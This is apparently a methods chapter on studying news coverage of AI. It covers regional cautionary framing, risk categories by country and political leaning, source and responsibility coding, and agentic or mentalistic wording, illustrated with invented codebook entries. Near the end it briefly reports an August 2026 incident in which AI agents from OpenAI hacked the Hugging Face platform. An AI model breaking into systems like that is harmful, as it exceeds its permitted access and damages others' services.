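Piper and Pearman next asked whether North American articles are still more cautionary after accounting for tone. They used region, model and prompt to predict whether an AI article would have at least one cautionary keyword, then added tone as a predictor. Without tone, North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely than others to have such a keyword. With tone, the gap shrank to 5.0 points, and it stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points when they left out each newspaper in turn. The gap with the Middle East disappeared after the adjustment, while the gaps with China and India shrank but remained.

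Tone and moral aren't independent measurements, so this result can't be neatly divided into two thirds general gloom and one third concern about AI. The same models coded both from the same article, and they judged tone by whether the article portrays AI positively, negatively or neutrally. An article that warns about AI will usually portray it negatively because of the warning.

To see what can go wrong, suppose there are 100 AI articles from North America and 100 from elsewhere, and a model has recorded which portray AI negatively and which carry a warning.

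| | Negative about AI | Of these, with a warning | Not negative | Of these, with a warning | All with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 50 | 40 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Elsewhere | 20 | 16 | 80 | 16 | 32 |

The share of articles that carry a warning is 18 percentage points higher in North American newspapers. But in both places, 80 per cent of negative articles and 20 per cent of the others carry a warning, so there is no gap after adjusting for tone.

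These numbers could have two explanations. North American editors may prefer negative stories on every subject, and negative stories about AI tend to end in a warning. In that case, the adjustment gives the right answer, because the warnings come from the general preference for negative stories. Alternatively, North American journalists may worry about AI in particular, and the model may mark their articles as negative because of the warnings in them. In that case, the adjustment removes what the researcher wanted to measure. More data of this kind would not show which explanation is correct.

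The adjustment can also remove too little of the effect of tone, because a three-step scale is a crude measure and the models will misjudge some articles. Some of the remaining 5.0 points could therefore still come from generally gloomy coverage.

A better test, which needs no measure of tone, would compare cautionary morals in the AI articles with those in the comparison articles. The question about a story's moral makes sense for any subject, and Piper and Pearman asked it about both sets of articles, but they analyzed cautionary morals only in the AI articles. If North American newspapers were also about 15 points more cautionary in the comparison articles, the gap would look like a general habit. If they were only 3 points more cautionary there, most of the gap would be specific to AI. Piper and Pearman have published the annotations, so anyone could run this comparison.

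In their abstract, Piper and Pearman attribute the pattern largely to general negativity in North American news, not to heightened concern about AI. In the body of the paper, they say only that the evidence is consistent with that explanation and that an analysis like theirs can't establish causes. The more cautious version seems right. The comparison set gives a decent reason to doubt that North American journalists are unusually afraid of AI, but the adjustment for tone adds little support for that doubt.

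### Risks in six countries

Coverage of AI can be equally negative in two countries but focus on different harms. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) examined which harms English-language news in six countries reports. They collected links from GDELT, a database that tracks online news, to articles published between January 2022 and October 2024. After removing aggregators and press releases, they had 178,172 links, but because of paywalls and dead pages they could get the text of only 31,252 articles.

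GPT-4o then listed the negative impacts of AI in each article, and 12,385 articles had at least one. It assigned each impact to one of seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks. Its average F1 score was 0.90 on 300 impacts the researchers classified by hand. The table shows the three most common categories.

| Country | Articles | Largest outlet | Socioeconomic and environmental | Misuse | Discrimination and toxicity |
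|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7,983 | Forbes, 10% | 37.4% | 31.1% | 20.2% |
| United Kingdom | 2,114 | The Guardian, 38% | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% |
| India | 1,255 | The Times of India, 47% | 28.9% | 34.6% | 15.5% |
| Australia | 561 | The Sydney Morning Herald, 40% | 34.6% | 38.7% | 20.5% |
| Israel | 266 | The Jerusalem Post, 71% | 25.2% | 35.0% | 25.9% |
| South Africa | 206 | Daily Maverick, 72% | 44.7% | 32.5% | 24.3% |

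The percentages are shares of the articles that report some harm, so they show which harms a country's outlets write about but not how often those outlets write about harm. An Indian newspaper could publish many more AI stories that report no harm without changing any figure in the table.

The researchers suggest that the history of apartheid may help explain why discrimination is prominent in South African coverage, and that the conflicts in the Middle East may help explain its prominence in Israeli coverage. They found that discrimination coverage differs significantly between countries overall, but India's low figure accounts for nearly two thirds of that result. South Africa's 24.3 per cent is based on 50 articles, and by a rough calculation its difference from the American 20.2 per cent could easily be due to chance, while Israel's is borderline.

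South Africa's high share for socioeconomic and environmental harms, which include inequality, job losses and weak regulation, is harder to attribute to chance. But it may not represent South African coverage as a whole, because nearly three quarters of the articles come from one outlet, Daily Maverick, which is known for investigative journalism. A sample drawn mostly from a tabloid or a business daily might have shown a different pattern.

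### Left and right in the United States

The same researchers sorted the 69 American outlets into five political groups, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Discrimination and toxicity came up in 36.1 per cent of articles from right-wing outlets and 24.9 per cent of those from left-wing outlets. This 11-point difference is slightly larger than the range across the six countries. Right-wing outlets also reported misuse more often than left-wing ones (43.1 against 36.2 per cent) and socioeconomic and environmental harms less often (25.7 against 36.7 per cent).

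Left-wing and right-wing outlets both ran stories that fall under discrimination, but they disagreed about who the victims were and who was to blame. Left-wing outlets reported mortgage algorithms that reject applicants of colour, and the wrongful arrest of a pregnant woman after facial recognition software identified her as a suspect. Right-wing outlets reported that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour, and that training on Wikipedia could make ChatGPT unfair to conservatives. Under misuse, right-wing outlets warned of governments making AI "woke", while left-wing outlets warned of AI that spreads far-right conspiracy theories.

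In framing terms, the seven categories are at best broad problem definitions. Coding the cause and the remedy as well would separate the two sides. The percentages alone could mislead a reader into thinking that right-wing journalists are especially concerned about prejudice against minorities, which is nearly the opposite of what the researchers found when they read the articles.

The groups also differ in more than politics. Roughly three quarters of the right-wing articles come from three sites, Hot Air, NewsBusters and The Daily Caller, and NewsBusters exists to accuse other media of liberal bias. Two business magazines, Forbes and Fortune, supply nearly four fifths of the "right-centre" articles. The 40.2 per cent of right-centre articles that discuss socioeconomic and environmental harms may therefore reflect business journalists' interest in jobs and regulation more than political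 leaning. Comparing outlets of the same kind, such as a left-wing and a right-wing daily newspaper, would better isolate the effect of politics.

### National newspapers and the trade press

*Thirteen Ways of Looking at an Algorithm* (Kessler, Ponniah and colleagues, 2025) compares national news about AI with coverage in the publications professionals read for their own industry. It draws on 3,770 articles on generative AI published between November 2022 and October 2023, from outlets such as the New York Times, Variety, The Hollywood Reporter and the technology magazine Wired. The study focuses on higher education and film, where generative AI caused immediate disputes. Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike in 2023, partly over its use.

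From close reading, the researchers derived five frames: intellectual property, labour, information use, surveillance and climate. Each has a positive and a negative version. The labour frame, for instance, can be about savings and efficiency or about job losses and lower wages. The researchers expected coverage, especially in trade publications for executives, to concentrate on ownership and productivity and to neglect the privacy and quality of life of employees and creative workers. They were still coding when they presented the project in October 2025, so this is only a hypothesis.

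The researchers narrowed their collection with search words for AI's possible effects on creative work, including "copyright", "labor", "privacy" and the stem of "plagiarism". Four of the five frames correspond closely to those words, so they were very likely to emerge from a close reading. A frame that can be expressed without these words, such as AI as an artist's new instrument, was less likely to appear.

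The choice of year may also have affected the results. Even a magazine for studio executives has to cover labour during a strike, so the trade press may have paid more attention to workers in 2023 than it usually does. A second sample from a year without a strike would help test this.

Some of the outlets are also hard to classify. The list includes Politico, The Hill and McKinsey, a consulting firm that sells advice to the executives it writes for. Grouping McKinsey's articles with those of reporters at Variety would make the trade press look more business-friendly than it is.

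### What English-language samples leave out

The six-country study and Piper and Pearman's study use only articles in English. *Landscape of Large Language Models in Global English News* also uses only English-language articles, 24,827 of them from 2018 to 2023, though its sources come from many places.

Paganoni and Becerra compared 836 English-language articles from Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States with 826 Spanish-language articles from Argentina, Chile, Mexico and Spain. Corporate investment and competition between companies were central in the English articles and had no direct counterpart in the Spanish ones. Rivalry between the United States and China appeared as a topic only in the English articles. Education, automation and job losses, and European regulation were more prominent in the Spanish articles. Comparisons between AI and humans were about equally prominent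 in both.

Some of this may come from the choice of outlets. The English list includes two business newspapers, the Wall Street Journal and the Australian Financial Review, while the Spanish list includes none. With up to 100 articles from each outlet, those two could account for nearly a quarter of the English corpus. The Spanish articles also came from the newspapers' own search engines, which favoured recent stories. Adding a Spanish business daily such as Expansión would be a simple way to test whether the missing business narrative comes from language or selection.

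A frame can also be missing from English-language lists because it depends on a country's place in the industry. In the master's thesis *When ChatGPT Took Center Stage*, Kung (2026) analysed 988 articles from four Taiwanese outlets: ETtoday, Liberty Times Net, United Daily News and the business newspaper Economic Daily News. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the outlets often connected generative AI with the country's competitiveness, industrial strength and national development. Kung describes the coverage as mixing optimism about technology with national feeling.

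A coder using Nisbet's eight frames would probably file such articles under economic development and miss their national angle. That angle changes what a story implies about regulation. When AI is presented as a product that foreign companies sell, restricting it might seem a sensible remedy for its risks, but when it is presented as the reason the world needs Taiwan's factories, restricting it looks like an attack on the national interest. Researchers could apply the risk and benefit categories Kung developed for Taiwanese news to coverage in South Korea or the Netherlands, which also have a large stake in making chips. Without such a comparison, nobody can tell how much of the national tone is particular to Taiwan.

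### One newspaper per country

Many comparisons use only one newspaper per country. The University of Manchester study, for example, compares the New York Times, De Volkskrant and Folha de S.Paulo, though these cover three languages. The study found all three newspapers more critical of AI than earlier work had suggested.

With one newspaper per country, a researcher can't separate the effect of the country from that of the newspaper, however many articles the sample contains. If 35 per cent of articles in one newspaper and 25 per cent in a foreign one present AI as a threat, sampling 10,000 articles from each would make both figures very precise. The researcher still couldn't tell whether the gap comes from the countries, from one editor being liberal and the other conservative, or from one newspaper being written for investors and the other for general readers. The spread among American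 outlets suggests that differences between outlets can be as large as those between countries.

Similarity is easier to interpret than difference. If newspapers as different as Folha and De Volkskrant present AI the same way, national culture probably doesn't determine how they present it. Even then, the analyst should check how much of the text comes from Reuters or another agency that both newspapers use.

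Like China Daily, The Jerusalem Post has many readers abroad, and India's English dailies reach a more educated and prosperous public than its Hindi or Tamil press. Such newspapers are reasonable sources for studying what diplomats, investors and foreign correspondents can read about a country, but a poor basis for claims about what most of its people read. The "Middle East" sample in Piper and Pearman's study is even narrower, since two newspapers from the United Arab Emirates supply 82 per cent of its AI articles.

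A sounder design includes at least three outlets per country, matched by type, such as a business daily, a general broadsheet and a popular newspaper, and covers the main local languages. Bilingual coders should code the same articles in both languages before the study begins, because a coding rule for "threat" or "responsibility" may not work the same way in translation. The researcher should publish the figure for every outlet alongside the national average. If the figures vary more between outlets in one country than the averages vary between countries, the national averages aren't worth ranking.

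## Identifying whose views AI news carries and whom it holds responsible

Two newspapers in the same city can cover an AI product differently because one interviews the company that sells it and the other interviews a teachers' union. Coders can measure such differences by recording who speaks in each article and whom the speakers blame or call on to act.

Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025), in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, borrow the term "standing" from a study of abortion debates. People have standing when journalists let them argue for themselves instead of only reporting what others say about them. In the cheating lead, the lecturers have standing and the sixty students don't. In the old-question lead, student representatives speak and the lecturers are blamed without a reply.

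### A codebook entry for sources and responsibility

An (invented) entry might look like this:

The coder lists everyone the writer quotes or paraphrases, leaving out anyone who is only mentioned or who declined to comment. For each source, the coder records their group (company, academic, government, interest group, member of the public, other) and whether they develop, sell or fund the AI system under discussion (yes, no, not stated). The coder also records who each source, and the writer, says caused a problem and who they want to solve it (user, maker of the AI system, organisation that uses it, government, other, not stated). The coder treats blame on a system as blame on its maker, and if there are two problems, codes each one.

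Coders could apply it to this invented paragraph from a follow-up story:

> Markwise, whose software checks essays for the university, said it had identified the sixty students' work within an hour. Professor Lena Hart, who helped design the software, blamed OpenAI for releasing a chatbot that leaves no trace in its text. The students' union said the software had also accused eleven students who wrote their essays by hand, and asked the university to stop using it. The education ministry declined to comment.

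| Source | Group | Stake in the software | Blamed for a problem | Asked to solve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markwise | Company | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| Lena Hart | Academic | Yes | OpenAI, for the cheating | Not stated |
| Students' union | Interest group | No | Markwise, for the false accusations | The university |

Without the union, the paragraph would still seem to set a company against an independent professor. A coder who recorded only occupations would count it as balanced, although both sources helped make the product. Newspapers don't always disclose such ties, so the codebook should specify where coders may look them up and how long to spend searching.

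The analyst should test whether coders agree on the list of sources as well as on the labels. Two coders might give Markwise, Hart and the union identical labels while only one coder also lists the ministry. A test that covers only the sources both coders listed will miss that disagreement.

### Developers alone and developers beside critics

Vicsek and colleagues made this comparison with their 208 articles, 100 from the Wall Street Journal, 60 from the New York Times and 48 from the Washington Post. Three graduate students coded 40 variables. Krippendorff's alpha generally exceeded 0.80, though this does not show which variables fell short. The researchers counted a source as invested if that person worked on the AI product under discussion, at a company or a university.

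| Sources cited | Articles | Mainly costs | Neither | Mainly benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only people invested in the product | 52 | 21% | 8% | 71% |
| Invested people and others | 115 | 32% | 22% | 46% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 71% | 17% | 12% |

The pattern is strong, but it doesn't show that the developers made the articles positive. A launch is already good news, and the developer is the obvious person for a reporter to call. When a system fails, its maker may refuse to comment, which would put the article in the bottom row. That row also combines reported stories with any columns that quote nobody. The newspaper matters too, because 58 per cent of the Wall Street Journal's articles stressed benefits, and it may have published many of the 52.

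Journalists can also be critical when they cite only one kind of source. Among articles that cited only invested people, 38 per cent of those in the New York Times still stressed costs, compared with 7 per cent in the Journal. When the researchers read the cost-led articles closely, they found journalists voicing their own criticism. These percentages are based on 52 articles split between three newspapers, so a few stories could change them a good deal.

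The cautious tone that Vicsek and colleagues describe comes mostly from the articles' wording. More articles stressed benefits (46 per cent) than costs (37 per cent), but most contained no grand promises, and remarks about AI falling short of earlier expectations were more common than hype. Hype was usually limited to one or two sentences linked to industry figures with a stake in the product. Just over half the articles mentioned shortcomings of the technology, and only five mentioned a fear of mass job losses.

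The overall balance between benefits and costs depends on the Journal's coverage. In the other two newspapers combined, about 46 per cent of articles stressed costs and 34 per cent stressed benefits. This caution may have continued after ChatGPT's launch, at least in newspapers of this kind. The University of Manchester comparison of three newspapers, which covers the period to September 2023, also found less hype than researchers had assumed.

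### The article's tone and the speaker's view

In the same 208 articles, 63 per cent of the 35 that cited a politician or government official stressed costs. That figure describes whole articles, so the politicians themselves may not have been critical of AI. Zai and colleagues had eleven coders identify the speaker of every frame in 1,588 articles from eight American, British, German and Swiss newspapers, published between November 2020 and November 2022. They found that politicians were among the speakers most enthusiastic about AI.

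Both findings can be right, because a minister may praise AI in an article that is mostly about its dangers. If coders record only the article's tone and the people in it, the minister counts as part of a critical story. Zai and colleagues' scheme is biased in the other direction. They recorded no position for or against AI under their "public accountability" frame, which covers calls for regulation and which politicians often used, so the comparison would miss much of what politicians said against AI companies.

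### Did industry lead the debate?

The best-known result on sources in AI news predates ChatGPT's launch by about four years. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) analysed eight months of coverage in six British outlets. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles were about industry products, announcements and initiatives. Industry supplied 33 per cent of the unique sources and academics 17 per cent, and 12 per cent of the articles mentioned Elon Musk.

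The Institute's press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, gives the 33 per cent as a share of articles. That is a different quantity, because one article can quote several people. Studies of sources use different units, so their percentages can't be compared directly:

| Study | Unit | Business | Academics or other experts |
|---|---|---|---|
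| Brennen and colleagues | Unique sources | 33% | 17% |
| Zai and colleagues | Frames voiced by someone other than the journalist | about 36% | about 31% |
| Vicsek and colleagues | Articles citing at least one such person | about 75% | about 64% |

The last column also covers a different group in each study: academics in the first, scientists in the second, and researchers, programmers and other experts without company ties in the third.

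*Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, by Lüders, Promies and colleagues, examined coverage in ten German newspapers from November 2022 to April 2024. Scientists and businesspeople appeared about equally often, which weakens the claim that industry dominates. The study also distinguished performative experts, who can build AI applications, from epistemic experts, who study how the technology works and what its limits are, and ethics experts, who judge it morally. Performative expertise dominated, and independent assessments of how well the technology works were scarce, which a count by occupation alone would not have shown.

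According to Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*, the media-monitoring company Carma analysed 12,000 articles from 2025 and found that chief executives were the most visible group of commentators, although they featured in only just over one article in ten. They were also the most consistently positive. Creators, NGOs and unions were the groups most likely to present AI negatively.

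### Academics with company ties

Coding a professor simply as "academic" can hide ties to industry, as the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (2019) shows. The researchers counted how often 114 news outlets, from 1980 to 2019, mentioned the 150 most cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. The 16 per cent with industry affiliations received 64.8 per cent of the mentions but only 18.3 per cent of the academic citations.

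A few famous people account for much of this, as twelve of the 300 scholars received 64.1 per cent of all mentions, and nine of the twelve had strong industry ties. More than half of the scholars in each country were never mentioned. It is also unclear whether industry ties lead to more mentions or the reverse, because companies hire researchers who are already well known. A scholar who joined Google in 2014 may count as affiliated for interviews given in 2005. Comparing each person's mentions before and after joining a company would help to separate the two explanations.

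### Counting speakers by computer

Zai and colleagues also used software to identify people and organisations named as the subject of a sentence in the articles. Politicians made up 32.8 per cent of the voices by this method, compared with 3.2 per cent in the hand coding, and journalists made up 14.6 per cent, compared with 62.6 per cent.

In a sentence such as "The minister visited a robotics laboratory", the minister is the grammatical subject but says nothing. Journalists rarely name themselves when they interpret events. The paper reports no significant difference between the two sets of shares (p = 0.22), but its test statistic, 56.2 with seven degrees of freedom, corresponds to a p-value far below 0.001. The reported rise of experts and politicians in AI news after ChatGPT's launch also rests on software, so somebody should check it by hand.

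The hand coding of speakers is also less reliable than its reported agreement of 0.72 suggests. That figure comes from a version of kappa that assumes coders who guess would choose every category equally often. Since journalists voiced nearly two thirds of the frames, coders could often agree just by choosing "journalist". Cohen's kappa, which accounts for this, would have been about 0.57 by a rough calculation.

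### Who caused the problem and who should solve it

Cause and remedy are separate frame elements, and an article can assign them to different parties. A columnist may blame OpenAI for a chatbot's invented facts and then advise readers to check everything the chatbot writes, making the company responsible for the problem and users responsible for solving it. Researchers who use a single code for "responsibility" would miss this difference.

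Lee and Park (2026), in *Framing Generative AI*, coded whom the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal held responsible for creating ethical concerns about generative AI and for solving them. They also coded the types of ethical concern and the technology's impacts on cultural, social, economic and political life. Societal and economic impacts came up most often. The newspapers attributed responsibility to society more often than to individuals.

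The choice of newspapers probably contributed to the economic emphasis, since Vicsek and colleagues found that the Journal stressed economic benefits noticeably more than the other two dailies did. The result on responsibility suggests that these newspapers present the ethical problems of generative AI as going beyond the conduct of careless or dishonest users. That makes their coverage closer to the old-question lead than to the cheating lead, with its talk of a betrayal by students.

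"Society" is a broad category, though. A writer who wants Congress to regulate AI companies and a writer who wants universities to change their exams both look beyond the individual, but they hold different institutions responsible. Carma's analysts report that in 2025 responsibility for AI's direction was shifting from governments towards AI companies and the businesses that use their products. A coding scheme that grouped governments and companies under "society" would not show that shift. The codebook entry above separates them, but this gives coders more categories to confuse.

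### The neglect of power

In *The Neglect of Power in Recent Framing Research* (2004), Kevin Carragee and Wim Roefs argued that researchers were cataloguing frames in the news without asking who sponsored them. Companies, governments and campaigners compete to have their interpretation of an issue adopted, with very unequal money, staff and access to journalists. Carragee and Roefs also thought researchers had reduced framing to a kind of media effect, which left out the political contest. *Power to the frame* (2011) similarly argues that framing research ignores the sociology of news production that flourished up to the 1980s.

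Source coding addresses part of this criticism. An analyst can say that company representatives voice most of the progress frames, or speak unopposed in a quarter of the articles. Lee and Yoon (2026), in *Power Ownership Matters, Not Political Orientation*, coded sources and responsibility in 746 Korean news stories about fake news around two presidential elections won by candidates of different political orientations. Because power changed hands, they could go further and separate the effect of being in government from the effect of political orientation. Being in government explained the coverage better. A study of AI news could similarly follow the same company or agency before and after it gained influence.

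Source coding can still understate a company's influence. If Markwise's press release called the essays "an epidemic of machine cheating" and a reporter repeated the phrase without quotation marks, a coder would credit the frame to the journalist. Some of the 62.6 per cent of frames that Zai and colleagues attributed to journalists may have come from press releases in this way, but the articles alone don't show how many.

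To find out whose views a news story carries, an analyst can collect the press releases that companies, universities and campaigners issued about the event and code their frame elements with the same codebook as the news. If the story gives the same problem and remedy as a company's release, and the reporter has added no cause or judgement of their own, the company probably supplied the frame. A mismatch is weaker evidence that the reporter framed the story independently, since the company may have briefed them by telephone.

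Interviews help explain how journalists choose their sources. Technology journalists told the Reuters Institute researchers about tight deadlines, traffic targets and the habit of returning to anyone who "has got a plausible manner and speaks well". One journalist received at least one email a day that mentioned AI. Some strongly denied writing stories from press releases, while others said they did so regularly. A tabloid reporter described reusing quotations that other outlets had already published, which would help a few researchers appear repeatedly.

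Journalists don't always describe their own work accurately, and few want to admit to copying. Observing a newsroom would show whom a reporter called, who didn't call back, and which critic an editor cut for space. Coding published articles can't identify the people who didn't call back or were cut, because they don't appear in the text. But observation is hard to do at scale. A researcher who spends three months in one newsroom learns mainly about that newsroom, and may have to wait weeks for a story about AI.

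## Measuring language that treats AI as an agent

The cheating lead describes a chatbot that "can write a passable essay in seconds", which makes the chatbot the writer. In the old-question lead, students "turned to ChatGPT", so the chatbot is something they use. Researchers call wording that makes AI the doer of an action agentic. Mentalistic language is narrower and attributes thought, knowledge or feeling to AI. Both can affect whom a story seems to blame, even when no source accuses anyone, so analysts code them separately from sources and responsibility.

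### Three rules and six sentences

An (invented) codebook entry might look like this:

Coders can check each sentence for action, thought and feeling. Action means the sentence makes an AI system the doer of something a person could also do, such as writing, refusing or thinking. Thought means a word credits the system with thinking, knowing, understanding, wanting or intending. Feeling means a word credits the system with an emotion or a bodily sensation. For each category present, coders record whether the writer states it, quotes it, jokes about it or denies it.

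Programs usually look for agentic sentences by selecting those with an AI system as the grammatical subject. This works as a first filter, but somebody still has to read the results. The filter would include "ChatGPT was banned from campus", where ChatGPT is the subject but does nothing, and miss "an essay written by ChatGPT", where it does the writing but isn't the subject.

Here are the rules applied to six invented sentences:

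| Sentence | Action | Thought | Feeling | Writer's use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students used ChatGPT to write the essays. | No | No | No | None |
| ChatGPT wrote the essays in under a minute. | Yes | No | No | Stated |
| ChatGPT knew what the examiners wanted. | Yes | Yes | No | Stated |
| "It understood the question better than I did," one student said. | Yes | Yes | No | Quoted |
| ChatGPT is reportedly sulking over the ban. | Yes | No | Yes | Joking |
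| ChatGPT doesn't understand the essays it writes. | Yes | Yes | No | Understanding denied, writing stated |

Four of the six sentences contain mentalistic wording, but only the third is the writer's own serious claim. A program that searched for mental verbs near "ChatGPT" would wrongly count "wanted" in the third sentence, where the verb describes the examiners. A search for "ChatGPT" as the subject would miss the student's remark unless the program worked out what "it" refers to.

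Coders need specific rules for some words. The most common problem is "said", because journalists nearly always describe a chatbot's text as something it "said" or "claimed", as Ryazanov and colleagues found. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), such verbs can encourage readers to see the system as an intentional speaker. One solution is a separate code for communication. Glessmer (2026) summarises a scheme by Nanna Inie and colleagues that has this code, along with codes for cognition, emotion, agency and comparisons with human roles. The scheme also includes suggested rewordings, such as "the students used ChatGPT" for "ChatGPT assisted students".

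Whether "learns" treats AI as a person depends on context. News From The States reports that Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune of Iowa State University found that news writers didn't typically describe AI in human terms, and that even "learns" didn't always do so. "Hallucinates" is harder to classify because it began as a word for a human symptom and is now the ordinary term for a chatbot's invented facts.

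News can also describe AI as human-like by comparing it with people. Bunz and Braghieri (2022), in *The AI doctor will see you now*, studied 365 articles on medical AI from 1980 to 2019 and found a tendency to present the systems as outperforming human experts. A headline such as "AI beats doctors at reading scans" makes this comparison without a mental verb.

### How often news about language models uses such wording

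The most detailed count for generative AI is in Nguyen and Wischnewski's *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* (2026). They collected English-language articles about AI published between 2022 and 2024 by 15 outlets in Europe, Asia and North America, then narrowed them down in stages.

| Stage | What they had |
|---|---|
| Articles about artificial intelligence | 18,032 |
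| Articles centred on large language models | 1,631 |
| Sentences with a language model as grammatical subject | 2,188 |
| Articles that present the model as agentic | 742 (45.5% of 1,631) |
| Articles that present it as mentalistic | 144 (8.8% of 1,631) |

Software selected the 1,631 articles by their wording and the 2,188 sentences by their grammar. Coders judged the sentences by hand, using the Mind Perception Dictionary, a word list for measuring how much writers attribute mental states, for mentalistic wording. Agreement between coders (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.76 for agentic wording and 0.78 for mentalistic wording, a little below the usual threshold of 0.80.

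The coders found no claims that a model had feelings. About 6 per cent of the 2,188 sentences, or roughly 135, explicitly denied that a model was an agent.

The 144 mentalistic articles make up 8.8 per cent of the articles centred on language models, 19 per cent of the agentic articles and 0.8 per cent of all 18,032 AI articles. The 8.8 per cent is a better measure of the problem than the 0.8 per cent, because most of the 18,032 articles aren't about chatbots.

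That figure may still be too low. The 2,188 sentences average only 1.3 per article, which seems few for articles centred on chatbots. The software would have missed many sentences unless it linked "it" and "the chatbot" to ChatGPT. The agreement scores cover only the sentences that the software found.

Mentalistic wording varied by outlet, and the New York Times, Singapore's Straits Times and the news agency AFP used it more than expected. Article length could explain part of this variation, since a long feature has more room than a short report for a sentence about what ChatGPT "knows". Agency copy could also contribute, since newspapers that print AFP's stories reproduce its wording.

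The three regions did not differ significantly (p = 0.75), but with so few mentalistic articles, the test could have missed modest differences. If the 1,631 articles were split evenly between the regions, the difference between any two would have a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points, which is large compared with an average of 8.8 per cent. The result rules out a large regional difference, such as 5 per cent in Asia and 15 per cent in North America, but not a small one.

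News may humanise AI less than what people write elsewhere. For a master's thesis, *Tracing the Humanisation of AI*, de Haan (2025) compared 23,000 news articles about ChatGPT and AI with 3.4 million tweets from 2020 to 2024. Humanising language was markedly more common on Twitter, where users often made ChatGPT the subject of "know", "say" and "think" and called it "he".

Researchers can also use a score instead of a list of verbs. *AnthroScore* (2024) describes a method that blanks out the name of the AI system and has a language model estimate whether a human pronoun or "it" fits the gap better. The score picks up phrasing that no list includes, but it reflects a field's jargon. "Understand" was among the verbs most associated with human-like descriptions only in papers on computational linguistics, where "natural language understanding" has been a standard technical term for decades.

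### Tool or social actor in Singapore

In *Exploring AI identity*, Tandoc, Seet and colleagues studied news about communicative AI, meaning software that communicates with people, such as chatbots and social robots. They coded 336 articles from three Singaporean news sites, published between June 2001 and September 2023, for whether the writers presented it as a tool or as a social actor. Their codes covered the human signals it gives off, its roles and its personal qualities.

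The articles mostly described the software as a tool. Three quarters mentioned no human signals such as speech or gestures. Writers presented the software as an assistant in 62 per cent of articles, a source of information in 53 per cent, a companion in 10 per cent and a friend in 5 per cent. Only 7 per cent used "he" or "she" for the software, and 6.5 per cent mentioned it having or displaying emotions.

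| Share of articles | 2001–2022 (231 articles) | 2023 (105 articles) |
|---|---|---|
| AI as an assistant | 67.1% | 51.4% |
| AI as a companion | 12.6% | 4.8% |
| AI as autonomous | 12.1% | 2.9% |
| Main frame is regulation and responsibility | 2.2% | 12.4% |
| Main frame is conflict | 2.6% | 12.4% |

After ChatGPT's launch, coverage included more about conflict and regulation but, if anything, fewer human-like descriptions of AI. The use of pronouns and mentions of emotion didn't change significantly.

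The falls are weaker evidence than they look. The earlier group spans more than two decades and includes products very different from ChatGPT. If it contained many stories about companion robots, the share for companions would fall as soon as reporters switched to essay-writing chatbots, even if they described each product the same way as before. The share for autonomy could fall for the same reason, because coders recorded autonomy when an article mentioned software acting without direct instructions, and a chatbot waits for a question. The figure for 2023 is also based on three articles. The coders' alpha for assistants was only 0.61.

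A list of human-like qualities can easily include ones that ordinary machines share. One code was the ability to react, which thermostats also have, and 70 per cent of the articles described the software as able to react.

The Straits Times supplied about four fifths of these articles and is one of the outlets where Nguyen and Wischnewski found more mentalistic wording than expected. The two findings are compatible because a reporter can present ChatGPT as an assistant throughout an article and still write once that it "knows" something. The average is also only 8.8 per cent, so an outlet can exceed it and still use mentalistic wording infrequently.

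### The dispute over human-like description

In September 2026 the Associated Press Stylebook, a standard guide for American journalists, posted that AI systems "do not think, feel, want or understand" and told writers to avoid language that gives the systems human characteristics. *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (Landymore, 2026) collected angry replies from people at AI companies.

Critics of such language think it misrepresents what the systems can do. In Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI*, the linguist Emily Bender and Nanna Inie object even to words that describe failures, because writing that a chatbot "ignored" an instruction implies that it could have paid attention. Davis adds in *AI needs a new vocabulary* that describing AI in human terms can exaggerate its threats as well as its abilities.

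Other critics worry more about blame. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, argue that calling models "agentic" can shift accountability from companies onto opaque systems. *Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings* argues that Jacob Irwin's case should have led to questions about OpenAI's testing and safety decisions, rather than a story about ChatGPT's apparent self-awareness. In Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*, Anika Collier Navaroli complains that reporters borrow this language from the companies. The Associated Press advises reporters to explain what a system does, how well it performs, who built it and whom it could affect. An analyst could turn that advice into four more yes-or-no questions for the codebook.

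One reply is that such words are often shorthand. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that an Associated Press film review had described the robot Optimus Prime as mourning and loving. "We routinely use mentalistic language without literal commitment," Shevlin wrote. Few readers of "my phone thinks I'm in Belgium" believe the phone has a mind. Bender and Inie (2026) admit in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* that some of their rewordings are clunky and longer than the original, which matters in headlines.

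Writers can also use human-like wording to criticize AI. Nguyen and Wischnewski found writers who called chatbots "bullshitters", which compares them to people who don't care about the truth.

The boldest defense of describing AI as an agent is that the description may be true. The argument intensified in August 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026) describes how the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold the incident in "plain English", with agents that "wanted" things and formed "civilizations". Anil Seth, who researches consciousness, called the account "dangerously misleading". Shevlin answered similar objections by warning that people who think of these systems only as tools will expect them to be more passive than they are. But Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who also works at Google DeepMind, wanted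 writers to drop words like "self-sacrificing".

Philosophers have a version of the same argument. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) finds that many theories of belief and desire imply that language agents, which are goal-pursuing systems built around a language model, can have both. On one of these theories, believing something is just being disposed to behave and reason in certain ways. Psychofunctionalists, who tie beliefs to the workings that psychology discovers in human minds, may disagree. None of this shows that a chatbot feels anything, and a theory on which an agent can "want" to finish a task doesn't support the phrase "giddy with excitement", which Patel's critics also picked out.

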